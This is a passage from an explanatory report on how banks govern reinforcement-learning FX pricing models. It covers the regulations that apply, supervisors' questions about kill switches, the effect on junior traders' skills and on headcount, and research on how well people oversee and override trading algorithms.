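With so many owners, everyone may assume that someone else has checked. Suppose the head of markets approves a higher inventory cap, the owner of the limit changes the setting, and the model's owner hears about it a week later. Nobody has checked whether the policy works with the larger position. The bank could prevent this by making one person the owner of both the algorithm and the model and requiring that person's approval for changes to the limits.

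The trader on duty has a narrower responsibility. SS1/23 holds model users accountable for using a model for its intended purpose and taking its known limitations into account. A trader who ignores an obvious fault has not met that responsibility, but can hardly be blamed for using the policy in a volatile market if nobody told them that the training data excluded such markets.

### Which rules reach spot FX

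MiFID II's definition of algorithmic trading covers trading in financial instruments, and EU law generally doesn't count spot currency contracts as financial instruments. RTS 6 therefore doesn't normally apply to a policy that only prices spot FX. If the policy also hedges with currency futures, which are financial instruments, RTS 6 can apply to that hedging.

SS5/18 goes further and applies to all of a firm's algorithmic trading, "including in respect of unregulated financial instruments such as spot foreign exchange". It covers firms that are already subject to the UK's algorithmic trading rules. If a bank trades shares by algorithm, the PRA's expectations on approval, testing and kill switches therefore apply to its spot currency desk too, but the wording doesn't clearly capture a firm that trades only spot.

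SS1/23 covers models used for any product. It defines a model as any quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn input data into output, which includes a learned policy. But according to the PRA, it applies only to UK-incorporated firms with permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. It excludes foreign banks that operate in the UK through a branch. ING is a Dutch bank whose currency traders work in London, so if they work for a branch, SS1/23 doesn't apply to their model.

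The FX Global Code covers dealers in many countries and addresses practices specific to currency markets, such as last look. It is voluntary and creates no legal obligations. A client can ask whether a bank has committed to the Code, but that commitment doesn't replace validation or a working kill switch.

### The American guidance and the word "agentic"

In the United States, the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) replaced guidance from 2011. The Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) issued it jointly in 2026 and expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

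The guidance covers complex methods that use statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into "quantitative estimates". It excludes rule-based software with no such theory behind it. Freezing a trained policy wouldn't bring it under this exclusion, because the policy would still be the product of statistical learning. A bank would be relying on a fine distinction if it left out a pricing model on the grounds that a spread is a decision and not an estimate.

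A more serious doubt comes from a footnote that excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" but keeps other AI models in scope. A pricing policy isn't generative in the usual sense, since it produces no text, images or code. Whether it is agentic is less clear, because the guidance doesn't define the term and researchers call any program that learns by reinforcement an "agent". However, the footnote's description fits recent systems that plan and carry out open-ended tasks better than it fits reinforcement learning, which JP Morgan was already using to place orders in 2017.

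The boundary became less certain in November 2026, when the OCC published a framework for examining what it calls "Super Intelligence", which includes generative and agentic AI. According to Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026), the OCC says that a simple rules-based agent with authority to initiate transactions could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting. The OCC evidently uses the word "agent" for rules-based systems as well as language models.

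SR 26-2 appears to cover a policy that passes a spread to conventional software, as ING's model seems to do. A policy that also sends its own hedging orders might count as agentic and so fall outside the guidance, but the text is unclear on this point. The distinction has limited practical effect, because the guidance sets no enforceable standards and the agencies will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act against unsafe or unsound practices, and they expect banks to choose suitable controls for systems the guidance doesn't cover.

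SR 26-2 also gives validators less power to delay a launch. Validation generally comes before first use, but the Federal Reserve accepts that an urgent business need may require a bank to use a model sooner. The bank should then tell the people affected about the model's limitations and consider tighter limits or closer monitoring. SS5/18, by contrast, requires successful testing before the firm approves an algorithm.

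| Text | Standing | Does it reach a spot FX pricing policy? | What it asks after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTS 6, as ESMA interprets it | Binding law, with non-binding guidance | Generally not | A test if the change is material |
| SS5/18 | Supervisory expectations | Yes, at firms already under the UK's algorithmic trading rules | Approval suited to the risk of the amendment |
| SS1/23 | Supervisory expectations | Yes, at UK firms that use their own capital models | Tests of material changes, including gradual ones |
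| SR 26-2 | Guidance without enforceable standards | Probably, unless the policy counts as agentic | Validation that reflects how often and how much the model changes |

### What US supervisors are asking

In June 2026, CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported, citing unnamed sources, that OCC and Fed examiners had started asking banks about AI controls such as kill switches during routine examinations. Its examples of AI use were lending, customer identity checks and sanctions screening.

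By October, regulators were asking more specific questions, according to Reuters' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). The OCC, the Fed and the FDIC asked what limits banks place on autonomous systems, how they monitor and approve the systems' actions, and whether they can trace each decision. They also asked what prevents an agent from exceeding its authority, whether people remain involved in key decisions, and how the bank can shut the system down. Two unnamed people described these questions, and all three agencies declined to comment.

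The October inquiries focused on AI agents in areas such as cybersecurity. Neither report mentions trading desks or pricing policies, so neither shows that supervisors have examined a system like ING's. The agencies were still gathering information, not telling banks what to do. The OCC (2026) had said in April that the agencies planned a formal request for information on banks' use of AI.

The OCC's November framework gives examiners a more organised set of questions, but National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* notes that it creates no new requirements. It suggests that banks keep records detailed enough to reconstruct an AI system's significant actions, and have procedures to suspend the system or reverse harmful actions. Good logs can provide a trading desk's records, and a kill switch can suspend the system. The desk usually cannot reverse a completed trade, so it has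 to show how it would hedge the position instead.

Euro zone supervisors are asking banks about restarting AI systems as well as stopping them. One of Reuters' sources said that banks there have to map where they use AI, including at their suppliers, and make sure they can switch systems off and on again in a controlled way. The source said significant gaps remained at some firms.

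## What happens to junior traders' work

A bank that switches off its pricing model may need people who can set prices without it. Traders used to learn this in their first years on a desk by watching a few markets and adjusting the spread as conditions changed. ING gave that work to its reinforcement-learning model, which Simon Bevan said had "freed up basically a whole person", the Bangkok Post reported.

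Bevan did not say that ING had dismissed anyone, or that the work had belonged to a junior. ING was rearranging its trading team to use its currency technology in other markets, so the trader may have moved. The "whole person" may also be several people's time added together. If five traders each spent 96 minutes of an eight-hour day on spreads, the model would save eight hours a day without eliminating anyone's job.

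### The tasks in a junior's day

The table divides a junior currency trader's traditional work into five tasks, though desks differ in how they share them out.

| Task | What can take it over | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Watching the market | The pricing model, for prices and volumes | Follow the news and spot faulty data |
| Adjusting spreads | The pricing model | Price large or unusual trades, and override the model |
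| Managing small positions | The model's skew, or separate hedging software | Deal with positions that approach a limit |
| Answering routine client requests | Electronic platforms that quote automatically | Negotiate large trades and settle disputes |
| Booking trades | Electronic platforms that record each trade | Enter telephone trades and correct errors |

Bevan's description of ING's model covers the first three tasks. Ordinary electronic trading can handle routine requests and booking without reinforcement learning.

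Junior traders still set prices for large, unusual trades. *A day in the life of an options trader at Citadel Securities* (Toulon, 2026) profiles Jamie, who joined the market maker straight from university three years ago. She quotes prices to clients for large trades in index options. She also discusses the desk's risk with colleagues before the market opens, so she hears how more senior people think about positions.

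On an automated desk, junior traders now monitor the model, explain its prices, test it and help decide when to stop it. Some of this work existed by 2016, when eFinancialCareers described the currency market maker XTX as having no human traders, only programmers, people who wrote the algorithms and analysts who studied how the algorithms performed.

The new tasks are harder for beginners to learn. When juniors widened a spread themselves, they could see within minutes whether clients stopped trading, and a colleague could explain what had gone wrong. Now they watch a model produce thousands of results, none of which follow from their own decisions. If a client asks why the spread doubled at 2.30 p.m., a junior can look up the model's inputs but needs some pricing experience to judge whether doubling it was sensible.

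Part of that experience is knowing the clients. In *How AI can give banks an edge in bond trading*, Benzschawel describes a study of client trades from his time as a quantitative analyst. A small group of clients, responsible for about a quarter of trading activity, correctly anticipated price moves in at least 60% of their trades. A trader who prices by hand learns to recognise such clients by losing money to them. Benzschawel argues, probably correctly, that a machine can analyse clients, inventory and market prices together better than a person can. But a junior who sees only the machine's final quote may never learn why one client gets a worse price than another.

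### Desk sizes since 2011

The research firm Coalition Greenwich, formerly Coalition, counts front-office staff at 12 of the largest investment banks. Its figures for fixed income, currencies and commodities (FICC) include sales, trading and research. The table's 2011 figure comes from IBTimes UK's *Barclays, HSBC, BNP Paribas among others cut front office staff* (2016). The figures for 2014 to 2020 come from CRISIL Coalition's *Coalition IB Index* (2020), and the last figure comes from Coalition Greenwich's *Coalition Index for Investment Banking* (2022).

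| Date | FICC front-office staff |
|---|---|
| 2011 | 27,100 |
| Early 2014 | 20,600 |
| Early 2016 | 18,300 |
| Early 2018 | 17,300 |
| Early 2020 | 16,200 |
| 2021 | 16,200 |

Reinforcement learning cannot explain most of the decline in the banks' FICC jobs. The banks lost 10,900 FICC positions, 40% of the total, between 2011 and early 2020, and about four-fifths of that fall came before early 2016. JP Morgan announced the worldwide launch of LOXM only in 2017, and LOXM traded shares, not FICC products. ING's currency model arrived in 2024.

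Reuters' *More fixed income business but 7 percent fewer traders at big banks* (2017) attributes the fall in trader numbers to tighter regulation, cost-cutting and more automated trading. The headcount figures don't show how much each cause contributed, and the causes also affect each other. A bank under pressure to cut costs has more reason to automate, and a rule that makes holding bonds expensive reduces the work for both people and programs.

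Currency desks shrank in a similar way. *Currency Traders Get Respite From Job Cuts as Revenue Sinks* (Nguyen, 2018) reports that the 12 banks had 2,467 front-office staff covering the major currencies in 2017, 30% fewer than in 2010. Headcount was slightly higher than in 2016, even though revenue had fallen by 21%. Amrit Shahani, Coalition's research director, said banks needed a full currency service to keep important clients. A desk may need a minimum number of people to cover its products and time zones, so saving one person's work may not eliminate a position.

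The 2021 figures are weak evidence that electronic trading affects headcount. Total FICC headcount stayed flat, but it fell in the major government-bond and currency businesses and rose in emerging-market credit, where trading is generally less automated. Revenue in the major businesses also fell that year, so weaker demand may explain part of the shift.

Headcount has changed little since. S&P Global's *Big investment banks set to cut jobs, pay in 2023* (2023) reports a 1% fall in FICC staff in 2022. Coalition Greenwich's *In The News* puts all front-office staff at the top investment banks at 51,000 in mid-2025, the same as a year earlier. Coalition Greenwich also reports that FICC revenue at the 12 banks in its index rose 10.5% in 2025, to $103.1 billion. It attributes the growth to volatility and geopolitical uncertainty, which can increase revenue without any new technology, though automation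 may have helped the same number of people handle more business.

These published figures are too coarse to measure the effect of learned pricing on jobs. ING, which is not one of the 12 banks, freed one position. If each of the 12 had freed ten, the total would be 120, or 0.7% of 16,200, which is less than the fall in 2022 alone. The effect of reinforcement learning on jobs is probably small so far.

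### Graduate hiring

Coalition Greenwich leaves rotating graduates and trainees out of its count, so if a bank halved its graduate intake, the figures would not change until the missing trainees would have moved into permanent jobs. No public data series appears to track these trainees on trading desks, and reports on graduate hiring across banking conflict.

Debasish Patnaik, a senior partner at McKinsey, said in 2026 that banks were cutting junior analyst classes by as much as two-thirds, according to The Straits Times' *Banks lay groundwork for mass workforce cuts as AI takes hold*. But according to newmoney's *Τράπεζες*, a Greek news report, banks are still hiring similar numbers of graduates and interns. Standard Chartered increased such hiring in its corporate and investment bank by 46%. Both accounts could be right, because Patnaik gave the largest cut, not the average. Neither gives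 a separate figure for traders.

The work graduates do can also change while the number hired stays steady. About 76% of this year's graduate recruits at Santander's UK business are joining programmes related to AI and data, up from 45% last year, according to newmoney. KPMG's *UK financial services to boost hiring in 2026* (2026) similarly found that 55% of 150 leaders in the sector expected to hire more staff this year, mainly for technology and AI, while early-career hiring lagged in some areas.

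The outlook for trading desks is better than the general warnings suggest. In a survey that Coalition Greenwich (2026) published in July, 52% of US share brokers expected to add staff who cover clients from the desk, and 48% expected to add trade assistants, often a junior role. The firm says that AI isn't slowing hiring on these desks yet. However, the sample seems to have been only 34 people, so 48% would be about 16, and they were describing plans. In fixed income, Oman Observer's *Banks plan trader hiring spree with uplift in business* reports that recruiters expected banks to spend more in 2026 on senior traders in particular, which would increase headcount without giving graduates more places to learn.

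Bank-wide job cuts are even less informative about trading. The six largest US banks cut a net 10,600 jobs in 2025, according to The Business Times' *Wall Street axed 10,600 jobs in 2025, most since 2016* (2026). Wells Fargo, which has a huge retail business, cut more than 12,000, so the other five together added staff. The six cut more than 5,000 jobs in the first quarter of 2026, but The Business Times' *Wall Street banks cut more than 5,000 jobs* reports that no executive linked the cuts to AI that week. Citigroup said AI tools were saving its trading teams about 1,700 hours a month. At 160 hours per person, that is the work of roughly 11 people at a bank with 224,000 employees.

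Savings like these may reduce hiring without ever leading to a dismissal. Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, said the bank could "make decisions not to hire and let the headcount drift down". If ING's model freed a position and ING later hired one fewer graduate, it would not announce this, and the person affected would never have worked there.

### Assistant or replacement

In 2017 ING unveiled an earlier tool, Katana, which it presented as help for its traders. Katana uses past bond trades to forecast what price could win a client's business. Quartz reports that the bank's emerging-market bond desk in London cut trading costs by 25% and made faster decisions on 90% of trades. Santiago Braje, who ran credit trading, said Katana would help ING do more with the same number of people. The figures came from ING, which had good reason to reassure its traders after announcing 5,800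 job cuts across the bank in 2016.

Katana suggests a price for each request, and the trader decides whether to use it. Traders can stay in practice by comparing the suggestion with their own judgement, at least if they form a view before they see it. The later currency model sets spreads without a trader's approval, so calling it an "assistant" would be misleading, though the term suited Katana. This is true even if no trader has lost a job because of either system.

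Roger Burkhardt, head of AI at Broadridge, expects junior work to change much more. Broadridge sells trading technology, so he has a commercial interest in that prediction. In *Leading the Last Human-Only Trading Desk*, he writes that teams of AI agents will increasingly do jobs now given to juniors, such as researching how a client's order was executed. He wants firms to redesign career paths so that new traders get richer and more challenging roles.

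The agents he describes are mostly built on language models. He would keep them out of live execution and market making, where he prefers predictable systems and would use reinforcement learning to refine their settings. A junior could therefore lose the work of setting spreads to a learned policy and client research to a language model. These changes could come years apart, and a bank that counted only the positions freed by its pricing model would miss their combined effect on juniors' work.

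Currency dealers at a 2024 conference were sceptical that AI would fully eliminate human oversight and asked who would be responsible if things went wrong, the Bangkok Post reports. In FX Markets' *From market-makers to matcha*, a currency trader who works for an investor says desks like theirs are often the same size as ten years ago because automation has widened the range of products each team trades. The trader calls part of this a "gut feeling", and it concerns a desk that buys from dealers and doesn't have to quote prices all day.

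### Bainbridge's argument

If people stay on the desk mainly to supervise, they have to be able to take over. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's paper on industrial plants and aircraft, argues that automation makes this harder. Designers automate the tasks that are easy to specify and leave the operator with the rest, including stepping in when the automatic system fails. The operator then has to handle the most difficult situations with little practice.

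Bainbridge observed that manual skill fades without use, so a formerly expert operator may overcorrect and make the process swing back and forth. Operators also find it harder to recall how the process behaves if they rarely use that knowledge. And they need time to work out what is happening. Bainbridge noted that plant operators would arrive a quarter or half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process, but a trader who takes over during a currency shock doesn't have that time.

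The early years of automation can be misleading. Bainbridge observed that the automated plants of her time relied on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack those skills. If a desk of eight traders replaces two experienced people a year with recruits, after two years half the desk will never have priced by hand, and after four years none of the original eight will remain. A test in the first year would show that the desk could manage without its model, but by the fourth year that result would not apply to the people on duty.

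In a fast market, an unpractised trader might make the mistake of quoting the euro with its usual spread of 2 pips. If a client sells the desk €10 million at 1 pip below the mid-price, and the mid-price falls by 8 pips before the desk can hedge, the desk loses 7 pips, or $7,000. A trader who has worked through similar markets might quote a spread of 10 pips instead. If the client still sold, the desk would buy at 5 pips below the mid-price and lose $3,000. The tighter price would probably also attract more sellers.

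A good automatic fallback weakens the argument for having juniors practise pricing by hand. If a fixed rule with a wide spread takes over as soon as the model stops, nobody has to quote 30 currency pairs manually. People still have to hedge the position, decide whether the fallback's spread is wide enough and judge when the model is safe to restart. Juniors need practice in those decisions more than in typing prices. Human pricing can also go wrong, as it did with Citigroup's $444 billion basket.

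### Drills, rotation and simulators

Bainbridge suggested that operators should control the process by hand for a short time in each shift. A trading desk could let a junior trade one currency pair by hand for an hour a week, with small trade sizes and a low inventory cap. If the model would earn $2,000 in that hour and the junior earns $1,500, the practice costs $500 a week, or $26,000 a year. The desk would also have to log the hour as an override.

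Junior traders can also practise while the model sets the quotes. The junior writes down a spread and a skew before seeing the model's, then compares both quotes with what the market did next. This trains judgement without any risk to the bank, but the junior never has to manage a losing position.

Junior traders can use simulators to practise handling rare events. A desk could replay currency prices from 16 July 2025, the day of the reports about Jerome Powell, and switch off the model halfway through. The replay cannot show how clients would have reacted to the junior's quotes. Bainbridge also pointed out that nobody can simulate a fault they haven't thought of, so she recommended teaching general strategies rather than fixed responses. The exercise has to stay separate from live systems, or its test data could produce real quotes, as Knight Capital's test data did in 2011.

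Rotation would send juniors to a desk where people still set prices, such as one handling large options trades. Many banks already rotate graduates, but usually to introduce them to different businesses, and a graduate could finish without ever quoting a price. Speaking about junior bankers generally, JP Morgan's co-head for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, Conor Hillery, said banks must be very careful that staff don't lose their understanding of the fundamentals, according to Al Bayan's *الذكاء الاصطناعي شرط جديد لتوظيف المصرفيين الشباب في «يو بي إس»*. He said the bank was trying to balance using AI for basic tasks with training in traditional skills, but didn't describe a programme for traders.

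No bank appears to have published results from manual pricing drills, so the best evidence comes from aviation. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised them. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse at these tasks.

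On a trading desk, the equivalent exercise would be to hide the model's suggestions and have the trader work out the inventory, the risk and a sensible price unaided. Casner and colleagues studied how well pilots kept skills they already had. They did not test whether occasional practice is enough to teach a skill to someone who never had it, such as a trader who has never priced by hand.

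## How well people oversee trading systems

A trader who supervises a pricing policy has to notice a fault, decide what to do and then act. The desk can lose money during all three stages, and afterwards it has to get rid of the position that the fault created. A simple formula gives the total:

cost = loss rate × (time to notice + time to decide + time to act) + cost of unwinding

Suppose a faulty policy loses $2,000 a minute. The trader takes four minutes to notice, two minutes to decide and half a minute to act, and selling the leftover position costs $5,000. The fault costs $2,000 × 6.5 + $5,000 = $18,000. An alarm that cut the time to notice to 30 seconds would save $7,000, while a faster stop button could save at most $1,000.

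Knight Capital lost an average of roughly $10 million a minute during its 2012 trading failure, so six seconds of hesitation cost about $1 million. Most of the delay came while its staff decided what to do. At Citigroup, most of it came before the trader noticed the mistaken basket, so a better alarm would have helped Citigroup far more than Knight.

The formula uses a constant loss rate, so it understates the cost of long delays. If a policy wrongly buys €1 million a minute while the euro falls by one pip a minute, the desk has lost $1,250 after five minutes and $5,000 after ten. Doubling the delay quadruples the loss because the position and the fall in price both double. The larger position also costs more to sell.

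### What inspectors found

Supervisors have inspected the controls at many trading firms, though mostly by reading documents and asking questions. In January 2024, ESMA launched a joint exercise with national regulators to assess pre-trade controls at EU firms that trade by algorithm (ESMA, 2024). The regulators had already sent questionnaires to a sample of firms after the flash crash of May 2022, which happened in the same month as Citigroup's error.

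ESMA announced the results of a common supervisory action (CSA) on pre-trade controls in July 2025. Most firms had built these controls into their trading and risk management, but their practices often differed and were "not always robust", according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA concludes CSA on pre-trade controls under MiFID II* (2025). The published findings don't give the share of firms that had controls, the number that fell short, or the severity of the shortcomings, which could range from one badly set limit to having no limits that work.

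In the guidance that followed in 2026, ESMA spelled out that traders cannot lift hard blocks and that parent orders need limits as well as child orders. Some firms had probably been getting this wrong, though this is an inference, because ESMA doesn't link each piece of guidance to a finding. ESMA also asks firms that let traders set their own soft blocks to train them to do so.

The FCA published a smaller and more detailed review in August 2025. It covered ten large, medium and small principal trading firms, which trade with their own money. The FCA read each firm's latest self-assessment, validation report and supporting evidence, then requested more data and met firms to discuss particular areas.

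All ten firms had adequate pre-trade controls. Many ran the checks on an internal server, so an order that broke a limit could not leave the firm. They also released new algorithms cautiously, and some began with small pilot trades that staff examined closely.

The FCA also found that some firms had not clearly defined or recorded who owned a control, and that some lists of algorithms did not name the people approved to operate them. Staff at such a firm could lose minutes during a fault working out who is allowed to act. It found that compliance staff at some firms had too little technical knowledge to challenge how an algorithm traded, and that some had a weak grasp of the controls.

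Workload was another problem at some firms, where a few staff had to investigate many market-abuse alerts. In a hypothetical example, two people receive 300 alerts a day and need five minutes for each. That is 25 hours of work, but they have only 16 hours between them, so they have to rush or leave about a third of the alerts for later.

The FCA judged that firms' self-assessments had improved since its previous review in 2018. It asked some firms for attestations, formal statements it uses to make sure a firm fixes its shortcomings. Its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a reply to a freedom of information request, gives the number as two.

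Neither regulator published how long staff took to spot a fault or stop an algorithm, or reported separately on learned policies. Their findings are good evidence about whether firms have controls but weak evidence about how well people use them, because a firm can fully document a kill switch that the trader on duty has never used under pressure.

### Trading without the floor

The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) closed its trading floor on 23 March 2020 because of COVID-19, which let researchers measure what the people working there had contributed. The NYSE was the only one of the 13 registered US exchanges that still used human floor traders, according to the University at Buffalo (2023).

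Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch (2025), in *Does Floor Trading Matter?*, compared how NYSE shares and similar Nasdaq shares changed after the NYSE floor closed. Nasdaq had no floor, so they attributed the difference between the two changes to the closure. They found that spreads widened and pricing errors grew. The University at Buffalo puts the increase in pricing errors at 2% to 6%, so an error of 10 basis points would have become 10.2 to 10.6.

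This effect is modest, and the timing makes it harder to interpret. The pandemic may have affected NYSE-listed companies differently from Nasdaq-listed ones, in which case some of the difference attributed to the empty floor was due to the pandemic. Two partial reopenings of the floor, which differed from each other, gave Brogaard and colleagues a useful second source of evidence.

Many people also kept working during the closure. The NYSE noted that designated market makers, the firms responsible for orderly trading in particular shares, continued to operate remotely. The study therefore measures the value of having people on the floor and doesn't compare supervised algorithms with unsupervised ones. Roesch gave two reasons for the result, both of which concern trading more than watching a machine for faults. Floor trading conveys information that electronic trading cannot, and clients can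 give a broker some latitude in handling their orders.

One of the floor's jobs, stepping in when an algorithm could not open trading in a share, was closer to an override. On the first day of the closure, the NYSE's chief operating officer, Michael Blaugrund, said that no human market maker would do this, according to Flanagan (2020), in *Trading Loses ‘Color’*. People may add most in this job. Quantpedia's *Do Floor Traders Matter?* quotes an earlier version of the Brogaard study, in which the effects were strongest around the opening and closing auctions, when trading is most complex.

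The NYSE's own figures are weak evidence for the same conclusion. When the exchange partly reopened its floor, Hertz and the airline group LATAM both started trading late in the day after regulatory halts, and floor brokers accounted for more than 27% of the volume in each auction. This shows that investors used the brokers in difficult cases, but the price might have been just as good without them. The exchange also has a commercial interest in showing that its floor is useful.

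Hu and Murphy (2020), in *Vestigial Tails?*, found that closing the NYSE floor improved one part of the market, the closing auction. Information about the orders waiting in the auction became more accurate, and closing prices became more efficient. The auction accounted for more than 10% of the day's trading, and while the floor was open, its brokers had near-exclusive access to the auction during the last ten minutes.

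In the published version of *Vestigial Tails?*, Hu and Murphy report that price changes in the closing auction were more likely to reverse on the NYSE than on Nasdaq. Suppose a share jumps from $50.00 to $50.40 in the auction and soon returns to $50.05. The closing price was probably too high, so a fund that had to buy at the close paid too much. Hu and Murphy attribute the stronger reversals on the NYSE to large last-minute imbalances, which arose because the exchange accepted late orders through its floor brokers.

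The two studies seem to disagree about the close, but they measured different things. Brogaard and colleagues looked at the quality of trading more broadly, while Hu and Murphy looked at the auction price and the information published before it. Both results could hold if brokers brought useful information to the market but a few of them, or their clients, also used their late access to move the closing price. For a trading desk, Hu and Murphy's result is a warning about letting a person change a price at the last moment, because that person can introduce a mistake as well as correct one, and nobody else has time to respond.

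### Students in charge of trading robots

Laboratory experiments can test more directly what happens when people are allowed to halt an algorithm. In *Humans in charge of trading robots*, by Asparouhova, Bossaerts and colleagues, 137 participants from two Australian universities traded a single invented share in 17 sessions of eight or nine people. Four sessions had only manual trading, and 13 had robots.

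The share lasted 15 periods and paid a random dividend averaging 50 cents after each. It was therefore worth $7.50 at the start and 50 cents less after every period. Participants knew this, but markets of this kind regularly produce bubbles, in which people pay far more than the remaining dividends are worth.

The robots followed fixed rules and did not learn. A participant chose a price, and the robot either kept an order waiting at that price or accepted other people's orders that met it. Participants could also trade by hand at the same time. In seven sessions they could halt a robot at any time. In three others they could not halt it until the period ended. Another three sessions kept that restriction and added a penalty for participants who did not start a robot in time.

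Participants who could halt their robots started an average of 11.2 per period and halted 9.4, or about five in six. The paper's text gives the share as one-third, but that figure divides the halts by the number of orders the robots sent. Participants launched a different robot after a halt only about once per period.

These interventions had no clear effect on prices. The average gap between the price and the share's true value was $1.72 when participants could halt their robots, $2.09 when they could not, and $1.79 with manual trading only. None of these differences was statistically significant. Only three sessions made starting a robot voluntary and halting it impossible, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit or harm.

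Manual orders seemed to steady the market against flash crashes, which Asparouhova and colleagues defined as unusually large price falls from one trade to the next. The odds of a crash were about 65% lower when a trade involved a manual order. But the odds of a sudden rise were roughly double when a small manual order accepted a price already on offer. These are associations, and people may have chosen to trade by hand when a crash was less likely anyway.

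Robot users earned no more on average than other participants. Among robot users, earnings rose with the number of robots launched but fell with the share of trading left to robots. The best results therefore came from combining robot and manual trading. Asparouhova and colleagues suggest that the skill of knowing when to use a robot may also make someone a better manual trader, in which case the combination may not have caused the higher earnings.

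The paper opens with the opposite advice from a practitioner, E.P. Chan, who found it "seldom a good idea to manually override a model". The experiment doesn't refute him, because the students had little training and used simple robots, while Chan was presumably writing about models that a professional had already tested. The students also probably understood their robots better than a trader understands a learned policy, since the trader didn't choose the policy's prices.

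### Whether explanations help people catch errors

Explaining each quote on screen might help traders catch more faults, but the best evidence from a financial regulator concerns loans. In an online experiment, the FCA (2025) showed participants algorithm-assisted credit decisions, along with different kinds of explanation, and tested whether they could identify errors. Some errors came from incorrect data about the applicant, and others from a flaw in the algorithm's logic.

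The FCA's *Credit where credit is due* reports that the type of explanation made a significant difference, but that the effect depended on the type of error. According to *FCA releases Research Note on the role of AI in credit decisions*, a summary by the Australian finance trade body AFIA, listing the data the algorithm had used made it harder for people to spot incorrect data but helped them challenge flawed logic. Transparency also made people more confident. A bank that asked traders whether they liked an explanation could therefore choose one that made them worse at catching some faults.

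A pricing desk can suffer both data errors, where the policy receives the inventory with the wrong sign, and logic errors, where it receives the right inventory but still skews its quotes the wrong way. A screen that listed 20 inputs beside each quote might help a trader with the logic error but make the data error harder to notice. Showing the policy's inventory figure next to the venues' figure would let the trader see the data error at a glance.

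The participants were consumers. Traders might do much better because they see such figures every day, or worse because they have to watch a stream of quotes while prices move. The FCA's result is useful mainly as a reason to test an explanation before relying on it, by inserting both kinds of error and counting how many the traders catch.

Even fairly accurate reviewers can raise many false alarms. In a pre-test described in the FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025), people judged 87.5% of cases correctly. Suppose a reviewer judges both sound and faulty quotes with that accuracy and checks 200 quotes, two of them faulty. On average, the reviewer would catch 1.75 of the faulty quotes and wrongly flag about 25 sound ones, so only about one flag in 15 would identify a real error.

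### Missed faults and needless stops

A supervisor can fail to intervene because the system is usually right. Suppose a policy has two faults in a year of 250 trading days, and its alarm catches both but also goes off by mistake four times a day. The supervisor hears 1,002 alarms, of which 1,000 are false. A supervisor who ignored every alarm would be right 99.8% of the time but would miss both faults. A firm should therefore judge its supervisors by the faults they catch and how quickly they catch them, rather than by their overall accuracy.

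A more selective alarm would change these numbers, but telling the trader to be more vigilant won't. If the alarm required both a skew in the wrong direction and a loss of $5,000, it might go off by mistake only once a week. About one alarm in 26 would then be real, which is enough to justify checking each one properly. The warning would come slightly later, because the desk has to lose the $5,000 first, and a trader out of practice at pricing will add to the delay.

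The opposite mistake is to override the policy when it is right. Suppose a trader overrides the policy 100 times a year. Ten of the overrides address a real problem and save $5,000 each. The other 90 drive away good trades and cost $800 each. The overrides save $50,000 but lose $72,000, leaving the desk $22,000 worse off. If the trader learned to skip 50 of the needless overrides but also missed one real problem, the desk would instead gain $13,000.

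The trader in this example would probably remember the ten successes. A bad quote that someone stopped makes a good story, but clients who went elsewhere because the spread was too wide show up only as a slightly lower total. The desk can roughly check the overrides by back-testing the quotes the policy would have sent.

A small experiment would better show whether the trader's involvement helps. When trades are small and all the hard limits are in place, the desk could randomly choose which minor alerts to show the trader. After a few hundred alerts, it could compare the results with and without the trader's involvement. It should not do this with serious alerts, because leaving a fault alone could cost far more than the information is worth.

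### Who should hold the switch

The trader in charge often knows the policy's normal behaviour best, but may be reluctant to stop it while it is making money. Risk staff have less to lose from a needless stop, but may be slower to see that something is wrong. Either should be able to stop the policy alone, but restarting it should require approval from both. If a trader had to spend three minutes finding a manager to approve a stop, a fault that lost money as fast as Knight's would cost another $30 million.

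If two people each have an independent 80% chance of noticing a fault within a minute, both will miss it only 4% of the time. The second person adds almost nothing if both are watching the same frozen chart, so risk staff need their own source of positions and prices. The FCA's findings on unclear ownership also suggest naming the person who holds the kill switch for every hour of trading, including lunch breaks and holidays.

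A firm can decide in advance how to respond to many problems. ESMA says that an alert may lead to a pre-defined response, such as stopping the algorithm in one instrument or market, for one client, or everywhere. It also expects firms to have written procedures for events such as repeated triggering of the same block. Traders can then act much sooner because they only have to recognise which case applies, not invent a response.

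Whether a trigger should be fully automatic depends on how often it would be wrong. Suppose a faulty policy loses $2,000 a minute, and a program can stop it within a second while a person would need a minute. The program then saves about $2,000 per fault. If each false stop costs $500, the automatic trigger saves money overall as long as it causes fewer than four false stops for every real fault.

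A milder response can trigger more readily because each false trigger costs less. Widening the spread for a minute might cost $50 in lost trades, so a desk could tolerate dozens of false triggers for each real fault, as long as the wider spread prevents most of the loss. The table applies this reasoning to a hypothetical desk.

| Sign of trouble | First response | What a person then decides |
|---|---|---|
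| The price feed stops updating | Withdraw the quotes automatically | When the feed is reliable again |
| The policy's inventory differs from the venues' records | Stop the policy automatically | Which record is right, and how much to hedge |
| The loss reaches a preset limit | Stop the policy automatically | Whether to sell the position at once or in stages |
| Volatility leaves the range of the training data | Switch automatically to a wide fixed spread | Whether that spread is wide enough |
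| The skew looks odd after a news report | Alert the trader | Whether the policy or the trader has misread the market |
| Markouts for one group of clients worsen over several weeks | Report to risk staff | Whether to restrict or retrain the policy |

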